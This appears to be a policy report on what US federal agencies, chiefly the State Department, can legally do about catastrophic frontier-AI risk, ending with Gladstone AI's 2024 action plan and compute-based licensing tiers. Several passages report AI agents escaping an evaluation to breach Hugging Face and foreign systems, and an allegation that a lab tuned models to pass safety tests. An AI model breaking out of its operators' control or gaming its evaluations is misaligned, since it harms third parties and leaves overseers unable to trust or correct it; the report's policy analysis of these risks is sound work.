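# What US federal agencies can do about catastrophic risk from frontier AI

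## Agency mandates and the AI risks they are measured against

Congress has not created an agency to oversee the most advanced AI models, but several federal agencies have powers that affect them. The State Department negotiates with other governments about these models. The Commerce Department controls exports and runs a center that tests new models. The Justice Department prosecutes people who commit crimes with AI, and any department can set terms for the software it buys. Congress wrote most of the statutes behind these powers before such models existed, to address other dangers.

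By late 2026, how well agencies' existing powers fit the risks from AI had become an election issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice in the November midterms. Several bills before Congress would let an agency block or halt a model. Whether the country needs such a power depends partly on what agencies can already do.

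### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, such as the power to demand records, refuse a license or impose a fine. It has no general power to protect the public, and a company can contest in court any demand that no statute supports. Congress usually authorizes a program in one law and funds it through separate annual appropriations laws, so an agency can have a legal duty but no staff to carry it out.

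The president directs the agencies, often by executive order. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for members of Congress, an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. In the classic case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Justice Hugo Black wrote that any such power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself (excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*). Courts still use the scale that Justice Robert Jackson laid out in the same case, under which a president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized the act, doubtful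 when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will.

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), stays within these limits. It imposes requirements on federal agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, must issue binding directives on protecting government systems within 30 days. The Attorney General must prioritize cases under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, but the order creates no new crimes. It only invites AI developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and a separate clause bars reading this as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The closing provisions leave every agency's statutory authority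 unchanged and make the order subject to available appropriations.

Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress" in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), because he saw no obvious basis for compulsory review in existing national-security statutes. The executive branch may still have authority to compel other actions. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Rozenshtein's view in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) is that the department most likely acted under a 2018 export statute. An executive order cannot create statutory authority where none exists, and a later president can generally revoke it.

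Companies can take an agency to court, and since 2024 agencies have been in a weaker position there. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* rule, under which judges had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron Framework* (2024) explains. Under the major questions doctrine, judges also want clear words from Congress before they accept that it gave an agency a power of vast economic or political significance.

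It is unclear how much force the second rule, the major questions doctrine, still has. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that a 1977 emergency statute did not let the president impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. They added that it applies even in emergencies and when foreign affairs are involved, which would matter for AI because the government usually justifies action there on national security grounds. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) called the doctrine "more tenuous" after the decision.

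*Loper Bright* is the stronger obstacle for an agency that wants to apply an old law to a new kind of model, because the agency must now convince a judge that the law already covers it. Congress can remove this obstacle by expressly delegating the power. Barczewski (2024), in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, thought that agencies might respond by limiting their more expansive interpretations and that Congress might draft more specific statutes.

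### Mandate, authority and capacity

People who say that an agency "can" or "cannot" deal with AI risk may be referring to its mandate, its authority or its capacity. An agency's mandate, or remit, is the set of purposes that a law or order gives it. Its authority is what it may legally compel a company or person to do or stop doing. Its capacity is the staff, money, expertise and access it has to use that authority.

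The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; since autumn 2026, CAISSI) is the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, so its mandate fits catastrophic risk from frontier AI about as closely as any in the government. But it cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and in June 2026 it had no statute of its own. That month the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, is in nearly the opposite position. It can impose a license requirement on a company overnight, by letter, but its mandate concerns what reaches foreign countries and foreign persons.

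An agency's capacity is harder to determine from statutes than its legal powers. In November 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer urged Congress to make sure that CISA had the staff, technology and funding to help defend water systems, hospitals and power grids. He also argued, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, that outside testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews of models. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, told SecureWorld that it was unclear which agency had the expertise and staff to evaluate models as fast as AI advances. Both men have a stake in the matter, Gottheimer as the sponsor of a bill and Gupta as a vendor, and neither remark is a measurement of capacity. Giving an agency a new power takes a statute, but a statute alone will not give it a team of engineers,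 which takes money and hiring.

### Frontier models, from training to release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. When the term entered policy debate, it already implied danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by researchers from universities, companies and policy institutes, used it for highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety."

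Officials and legislators need a test for deciding whether a rule covers a particular model, and they have chosen different ones. The White House order covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). It would not cover a model that was very useful to someone developing biological weapons but of little use to a hacker. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, uses training cost and revenue. It would cover a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers it to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This test is easy to apply, but it would miss a dangerous model that cost little to train or has not yet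 earned much.

To train a model, a developer uses computers to repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. After training, the model is tested and may be used for the developer's own research and programming, including work on the next model. This internal use can begin before any release and continue after it.

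Developers release models in two main ways. Some publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send queries and receive answers over the internet, which allows the developer to filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would not affect these customers, because the weights never leave the developer's servers.

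The stage matters legally because many federal powers apply only when there is, for example, a sale, a shipment or a consumer. Training and internal use may involve none of these. Some recent bills would address this directly. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a model before its developer deployed it, even internally.

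### Three routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk means the chance of very large or irreversible harm, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI systems. The term excludes many AI harms that people reasonably worry about, including lost jobs, biased decisions and ordinary fraud. Agencies may have ample power to address those harms but little power to address catastrophic ones.

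The most familiar route is misuse, in which a person uses the model as a tool, for example to help make a pathogen or break into the controls of a power grid. The government has focused mainly on this route. Gottheimer's own bill, as MeriTalk described it, would have the NSA check before release whether a model could help someone mount a major cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, set up in November 2026, likewise has a mandate that presupposes a human wrongdoer. Its purpose is to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad," as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

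Loss of control occurs when a model causes harm by acting against the intentions of the people who run it, and they cannot reliably stop it. The main concern is AI agents, which are models set up to take actions, such as running code or logging in to other computers, with little supervision. An agent might pursue the goal of a test by means that nobody approved and reach systems outside the test. Prosecutors look for a person who meant to break the law, but in such a case they may find only engineers who misjudged their own safeguards.

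The remaining route is theft of the weights by a hostile state. The thief can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or off switch, and can train it further for its own purposes. The state's own services may then misuse the model, or a foreign laboratory may lose control of it. Theft deserves separate treatment because it is the last point at which a US agency could have prevented either outcome. The White House order refers to protecting intellectual property from theft by adversaries, which treats the loss as mainly commercial and strategic.

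The likelihood of each of these outcomes is disputed. It does not affect whether the law covers them, but it does affect how much effort is justified to close a gap.

### Four test situations

It is easier to judge an agency's power over four concrete situations than over "AI risk" in general, because each situation involves different facts that a statute might cover.

1. A foreign state obtains the weights of a frontier model. Its hackers steal them from the developer's servers, or an insider sends them.
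2. A user in a foreign country reaches a dangerous model over the internet. The weights stay in the United States, and only questions and answers cross the border.
3. An American in the United States uses a model to prepare mass harm. No foreign person takes part and nothing leaves the country.
4. A model escapes its operators' control during the developer's own training or testing. There is no customer and no export, and perhaps nobody outside the company knows.

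The four leave out models that foreign companies build abroad, over which American agencies have much less power. They cover the three routes to catastrophe, and misuse appears twice because the user's location can change which laws apply.

Something close to the escape during testing has already happened, though it may look like the most speculative of the four. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began inside one of OpenAI's own evaluations and involved an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran introduced their Kill Switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. As Broadband Breakfast noted, the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberate attack on a system to find its weaknesses), and it covers only systems offered to third parties.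 The bill might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach.

Views differ on whether existing mandates cover all four situations and, if they do not, whether the gap calls for new law. One view, close to the outlook of the White House order, is that agencies can manage the danger with their existing powers and developers' voluntary cooperation, without regulation that would slow American companies. The other is that old statutes can provide only part of the oversight needed and that robust oversight, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, "would almost certainly require new legislation."

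## The State Department: diplomacy, arms control and foreign threats

The State Department conducts US foreign relations. Its basic statute directs the Secretary of State to handle correspondence and negotiations with other governments as the president instructs. Most of this work is persuasion, which needs no legal power over anyone. The department can require or forbid action in only a few areas, all of which concern foreigners or Americans' dealings with them. It licenses exports of weapons and military know-how, helps impose sanctions, and decides through its consular officers who gets a visa.

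Diplomacy can lead to rules for American companies, but usually only with the help of Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not on his own turn a treaty obligation into domestic law if the treaty needed legislation to take effect. If American negotiators promised China that US laboratories would report every dangerous malfunction, that promise alone would not legally require the laboratories to do so.

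The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can bind private firms, though no comparable treaty exists for AI. The Senate approved the convention in 1997, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998, and American chemical companies have since had to file declarations and admit international inspectors. The State Department leads US participation in the treaty, while the Commerce Department deals with most of the companies.

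### Military exports

The department's strongest legal power comes from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The act lets the president control exports and imports of "defense articles and defense services" to further world peace, national security and foreign policy, and presidents have delegated most of the export power to the Secretary of State. The department's rules under the act, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), include the United States Munitions List. The list has 21 categories, including firearms, missiles and military electronics, and also covers the technical data needed to build or operate such items.

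Sending a listed item abroad generally requires a license from the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign employee in the United States also counts as an export. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

None of the 21 categories names general-purpose AI models. The list can cover software written for a listed weapon, and it could cover a commercial model that a company had adapted for one. Officials do not appear to apply the list to ordinary commercial models. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models came from the Commerce Department, whose export rules do not cover items that the State Department exclusively controls.

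The department could probably add such models to the list. Under the ITAR, an item can qualify if it provides a "critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants control, and a civilian purpose does not by itself exempt it. A model that finds unknown flaws in foreign governments' software might well meet that test. The Secretary of Defense would have to agree to the addition, and the department would have to write a description that separated the dangerous models from the rest. Until it amends the list, the directorate can use Category XXI, a catch-all for items that no other category describes.

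The department would have a stronger position in court than most agencies because the act bars judges from reviewing its decision to designate an item as a defense article. *Loper Bright* would therefore matter less here. The bar does not block constitutional claims, however. In the 1990s, the department treated civilian encryption software as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a license. A federal district judge ruled in 1996 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint on speech. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control that year. It is unsettled whether model weights count as speech in the way that Bernstein's source code did, but a developer that wanted to publish its weights could cite his case as precedent.

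Listing would burden a developer heavily. The company would have to register with the directorate even if it exported nothing, because the ITAR requires manufacturers of defense articles to register. It would need authorization to give foreign staff access to the model's weights or to send the weights to a data center abroad. The department's policy is to deny licenses for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others. However, Americans could train, test and run the model inside the United States without a license. The directorate would learn from the registration who owned the company, but not how the model behaved in testing.

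The existing list might also apply to what a model produces. Several categories cover technical data on missiles, military chemical and biological agents, and nuclear weapons. If a commercial model gave a foreign user controlled design details, the government could argue that the developer had exported technical data, much as if one of its engineers had emailed them. The argument has obvious weaknesses, since the ITAR exempts information in the public domain, where models get much of their information, and a criminal case would require proof that the company acted willfully. Even so, the argument could give a developer a reason to filter such answers.

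### Sanctions and visas

Sanctions target foreign persons by restricting Americans' dealings with them. Once the government puts a foreign company or hacking group on a blocking list, Americans must freeze its property and stop doing business with it. An American AI developer, for example, would have to close any account the company or group held. The Treasury Department administers most of these lists under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The State Department advises on many of the designations and makes some itself, including those of foreign terrorist organizations and of people who help spread weapons of mass destruction.

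Two of these programs would apply to the theft of model weights. A 2015 executive order, since amended, allows sanctions for major cyberattacks, including those that steal trade secrets. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, directs the president to sanction foreign persons who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. Both apply after the theft, when sanctions can make it harder for the thief to do business but cannot recover the copied weights.

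Visa refusals offer a little more prevention. Consular officers can refuse a visa to someone they have reasonable grounds to believe is coming to break American export laws. This might keep out a would-be insider, but only if someone already suspects him.

### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

In March 2026 the State Department launched the Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced nearly a year earlier as part of a reorganization. According to ABC News, the bureau has five offices. Three handle the security of computer networks, critical infrastructure and space. The Office of Disruptive Technology covers AI, and the fifth assesses threats.

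Anny Vu, who recently served as acting head of the US embassy in Beijing, leads the Bureau of Emerging Threats. The bureau reports to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, according to JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. Officials told ABC News that it would focus on China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and foreign terrorist organizations.

The department's spokesman, Tommy Pigott, said the bureau would address threats in cyberspace, outer space and critical infrastructure, and "through the misuse of disruptive technology like AI and quantum." The officials' list of adversaries shows whom they expect to misuse it. Their statements at the launch did not mention any work on accidents at American developers or models that escape control. A spokesman's summary is weak evidence of a bureau's full remit, though, and Pigott also referred to threats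 "in the decades ahead," which could cover almost anything. The bureau might also become involved in an accident by mistake, if an escaped AI agent attacked a power company and analysts at first took it for a foreign operation.

The bureau's capacity is hard to judge. When the bureau opened, the department had not disclosed its budget, its staffing or how it would work with the NSA and CISA, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. David Small of the security company Xcape expected the bureau's early work to lean toward sanctions and treaty-writing because career diplomats were running it. He advised companies to keep relying on CISA for technical defense. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security firm, thought the department was right to place the bureau under the arms control under secretary, because this put cyber and AI in the same strategic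 discussion as nuclear weapons. But he questioned whether diplomats could work fast enough.

Several other parts of the department deal with AI. The Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability handles strategic stability and the risk of escalation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* considered it the natural bureau to handle the arms control side of talks with China. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, runs Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for American AI data centers. The department also helps review Commerce Department export licenses. It helped draft the restrictions on AI chips that took effect in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The special envoy for critical and emerging technology helped lead the first AI talks with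 China in 2024, but the position ended with the change of administration.

### The cable on the "kill switch"

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models created an unexpected problem for American diplomats. Anthropic suspended access to the models worldwide, and although the US government lifted the ban later that month, foreign customers had seen that it could cut off their access overnight. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies." Asian technology executives advertised their own models as alternatives.

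On July 16, Rubio sent talking points to US diplomats around the world. Reuters reviewed the cable, and The Jerusalem Post published the Reuters report as *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. Rubio instructed diplomats to respond that the government had no "magic button," and that a pause in narrow uses, or a 30-day testing window before the release of a powerful technology, was not a kill switch. The cable did not name Anthropic or Trump's June 2 executive order. It referred to "requiring" the testing window, although the order made that review voluntary.

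Rubio's larger concern was commercial. He told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, such as rules that make American companies store data locally or pay network fees. He also told them to promote American AI as the best available and to describe efforts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of resources. This falls well within the department's mandate to represent American interests abroad and required no new authority. But the cable included no instructions to reduce the risk from the models themselves.

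Each time Washington uses export powers to cut off foreign users from a dangerous model, it gives foreign customers more reason to buy elsewhere, possibly from a developer the United States has no control over.

### The incident channel and dialogue with China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Accounts differ on why they led to so little. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade and politics. Asia Society put more of the blame on the American side, saying it was staffed by generalists without technical capacity or authority over frontier models. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use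 nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. By September, the incidents involving OpenAI's agents had given the subject some urgency. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), citing sources briefed on the plans, reported that Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20 but kept chip export controls out of the talks.

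On September 25, after Xi's state visit, the White House announced that the United States and China had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. They had also agreed to set up a bilateral channel for incidents. China published nearly identical wording but called it an AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

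The announcement left most practical questions open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House also did not name the bodies that would operate it, according to *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (Arab48, 2026). The same report said that Bessent and Chinese officials had discussed both uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. If the finished channel covers both, it will address loss of control more directly than anything officials have said about the Bureau of Emerging Threats.

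The Treasury Department leads the talks on the American side, although the State Department has the diplomatic mandate and the arms control specialists. Asia Society attributed Treasury's lead to the talks' origin in the trade negotiations, which Trump had assigned to Bessent. It added that Treasury had not traditionally played a major role in AI and that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate all the agencies with a claim to take part.

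It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. On November 10, Bessent said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents discussed AI when they met on November 19. Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The official Chinese account mentioned neither the dialogue nor the channel. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at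 Third Summit* (2026).

The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention a separate session of the dialogue either. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or the experts may have met without publicity. The military commitment, if it holds, goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it does not cover a commercial laboratory that loses control of its own model.

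### The four situations

The theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign state fits the State Department's mandate well, but the department's tools mostly punish or deter. It can protest, revoke visas and support sanctions after a theft, though it cannot order the developer to improve its security beforehand. Placing the model on the Munitions List would make it a crime for an insider to send the weights abroad without a license and would push the company to restrict access. Hackers working for a foreign government would ignore the license requirement.

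When a foreign user reaches a dangerous model over the internet, the department can ask that user's government to act. Sanctions would require the developer to refuse service to a sanctioned person, but the developer would first have to identify that person. The department could also try to apply the ITAR to the model's answers, or list the model as a defense article and treat access to it as a defense service, which includes helping foreigners with defense articles. It is uncertain how much ordinary online use either approach would cover. The department's existing powers probably would not cover a user who is not under sanctions and whose request involves no controlled military data.

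The department has almost no role when an American uses a model inside the United States to prepare mass harm. Even if the model were on the Munitions List, using it domestically would not require an export license. The department would become involved only if investigators found a foreign supplier or a link to a foreign terrorist organization.

The department has no power to inspect the laboratory, demand a report or stop the run when a model escapes during its developer's own training or testing. Its role begins once the effects reach another country, which has already happened. Chen reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In such cases, diplomats can explain what happened and help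 the affected government contact the company.

### Loss of control across borders

Those foreign incidents are a reason not to judge the department only by what it can compel. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can damage computers in any country, and American law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from letting one escape. A malfunction could also look like a deliberate attack. Bessent told his New York audience that the dialogue was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." If a runaway American agent shut down a Chinese hospital or power plant, a credible warning from Washington might matter more than any later fine on the developer.

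The need for diplomacy is fairly easy to accept, but how much it should try to achieve is harder to settle. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has argued for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this would turn the talks into an arms control negotiation that neither side was ready for. They wanted regular exchanges between technical experts on testing and on keeping models within safe environments, with each country acting for its own reasons rather than in return for concessions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set a limit for the administration, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

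Even the modest version depends on domestic action. Paul Triolo, a China and technology analyst, told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the work would also need dedicated technical staff. The State Department could help negotiate the threshold, but it has no general authority to make developers report accidents, so the channel would have to rely on what companies volunteer or what other agencies can find out.

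## The 2024 action plan commissioned by the State Department

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a study of the risks of advanced AI. The bureau mostly dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI, won the contract. The contract was worth $250,000, according to public records cited in TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*.

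The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris ran Gladstone and had been briefing the government since 2021. They told TIME that officials often agreed the risks were serious but said another team was responsible for handling them. The nonproliferation bureau was the first office they found with a mandate to deal with the subject.

The brothers wrote the study, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. It called for emergency safeguards, a licensing agency and eventually a treaty. They delivered it to the department on February 26, 2024, and published it on March 11. Its first page states that its views are not those of the department or the US government, and a department official repeated this to CNN (Egan, *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*). The department did not answer TIME's question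 about whether the bureau had added AI to its list.

### The risks and the evidence

Harris and colleagues counted events up to and including human extinction as catastrophic, and they sorted the risks into two categories. The first is weaponization, in which someone uses an AI system to design or carry out an attack, such as a biological or cyber attack. This includes attacks by a foreign power that has stolen a model's weights from an American developer. The second is loss of control, in which a system becomes so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain it. Harris and colleagues attributed this danger to a failure of alignment, the work of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend.

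According to the action plan, competition made both risks worse. The leading laboratories were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the plan defined as a system that outperforms humans in all economically and strategically relevant areas. The first company to succeed might collect most of the profits, so each laboratory had a strong reason to build bigger models quickly and little immediate reason to pay for safety measures that earned nothing, even if its managers were worried.

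The evidence came largely from conversations over thirteen months with more than 200 people, including government officials, security experts and staff at the main AI laboratories. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that the team had also sought out skeptics and asked weapons experts from across the government to look for flaws in its analysis and recommendations.

Some of the laboratory staff anonymously made serious allegations. One described a lax approach to safety, and another said their laboratory expected to build an AGI soon but could not contain it, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. Many technical staff doubted that their employers' security could withstand a sustained campaign of theft. An expert with direct knowledge of one laboratory believed it was adjusting its models to pass safety tests. The action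 plan advised regulators not to rely heavily on such tests, because a test can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that a model has none.

Gladstone also asked some laboratory staff to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone cautioned that these estimates were informal and likely subject to significant bias, as Egan noted. The sample was also very small. Edouard Harris wrote on Twitter that the team had polled "a handful" of researchers in December. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the thread in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024).

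In the thread, Harris worded the question differently, as the chance of ending up "on a path to" a catastrophic outcome during 2024, which is much harder to check afterwards than whether an incident occurred. No such incident came to light in 2024, but even the highest estimate had put the chance of one at 20%. The figures are evidence that some people inside the laboratories were worried, but they don't measure the risk.

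### The plan

Harris and colleagues arranged their recommendations in five "lines of effort," starting with steps the president could take quickly and ending with international law.

1. **Interim safeguards.** Over one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose temporary safety rules on developers, create a task force to oversee them and tighten controls on the supply chain. The controls would include export restrictions on AI chips.
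2. **Government capacity.** Agencies would train officials, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans.
3. **Safety research.** The government would pay for research on alignment and security, and develop standards for building and using AI responsibly.
4. **A regulator and a liability law.** Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to make rules and license models. It would also set civil and criminal liability for harm and define emergency powers.
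5. **International safeguards.** The United States would seek a treaty, an International AI Agency to verify compliance, and a joint regime with allies to control the supply chain.

The first step raised a legal problem because the plan called for the president to impose the temporary rules before Congress acted. The plan named four statutes that might allow this, including the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing industry in the national interest. It conceded that these laws might not apply, according to Mowshowitz's detailed review. The fallback was to ask companies to follow the rules voluntarily. Mowshowitz doubted that the major developers would accept a voluntary limit on training without much stronger evidence of danger.

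Gladstone suggested that the government explore tying chip export licenses to built-in technology that could show whether a buyer was using the chips for a large training run. Gladstone had a commercial interest in the second step because its business was training officials.

The fourth step would have changed the law most. Developers would owe a duty of care, which would include securing model weights and preventing their systems from breaking into other people's computers. Serious violations would be crimes. The action plan also recommended that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time. In an emergency, officials could suspend a license, order a company to disable certain abilities or, in the extreme case, halt development across the industry. A company could sue for its losses if the order later proved unjustified.

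Requiring a license to train a model would let the government intervene before any sale, export or release, so the rule would cover a model that escapes during its developer's own testing.

### Licensing by training compute

The action plan bases its licensing scheme on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is useful for licensing because a developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

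The action plan bases its limits on a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matched the best existing one. A regulator would decide how much warning the government needed and set the limits accordingly. The plan's worked example aims for a breakout timeline of 18 months for a model equal to OpenAI's GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

That would have been a severe limit. Mowshowitz cited an outside estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at typical efficiency, could perform that many operations in 18 months, and Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

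The example divided models into four tiers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, widely used at the time, that covers 57 academic and professional subjects.

| Tier | Training compute | Treatment in the example | Models of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ FLOP | Lightest; developers could presumably publish the weights | GPT-2 |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer must check the model's MMLU score | GPT-3 |
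| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, or at least 70% on MMLU | A leak of the weights counts as irreversible and a possible national security risk | GPT-3.5 |
| 4 | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Too dangerous to develop for now | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra |

By these numbers, GPT-4, which was already a year old, belonged to a class of models that nobody should yet build. TIME, however, wrote that the proposed ban might start just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. In either case, the next generation of models would have been illegal until the regulator raised the limit.

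Gladstone's team replied in the comments on Mowshowitz's review that the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations." The team said the examples were meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent limits, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but still expected readers to treat the numbers as a proposal. He would have started the Tier 3 requirements at 10²⁶ FLOP and set an outright ban no lower than 10²⁷.

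Developers passed the example limits quickly. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on chip exports defined the frontier as 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the level of GPT-4's generation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, or fifty times the Tier 4 limit. Developers publish little about the compute behind their 2026 models, but any leading American model would be very unlikely to fall below Tier 4.

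Other developers needed less compute to reach the same abilities. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its weights. R1 outperformed the original GPT-4 on difficult mathematics and programming, yet the published figures for its base model imply only about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. On compute alone, it would have been in Tier 3. The exam score became outdated in the opposite direction, by rating small models too highly. By mid-2024, a version of Google's Gemma 2 small enough to run on a good laptop scored 71% on MMLU, which would also have put it in Tier 3.

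### Objections and replies

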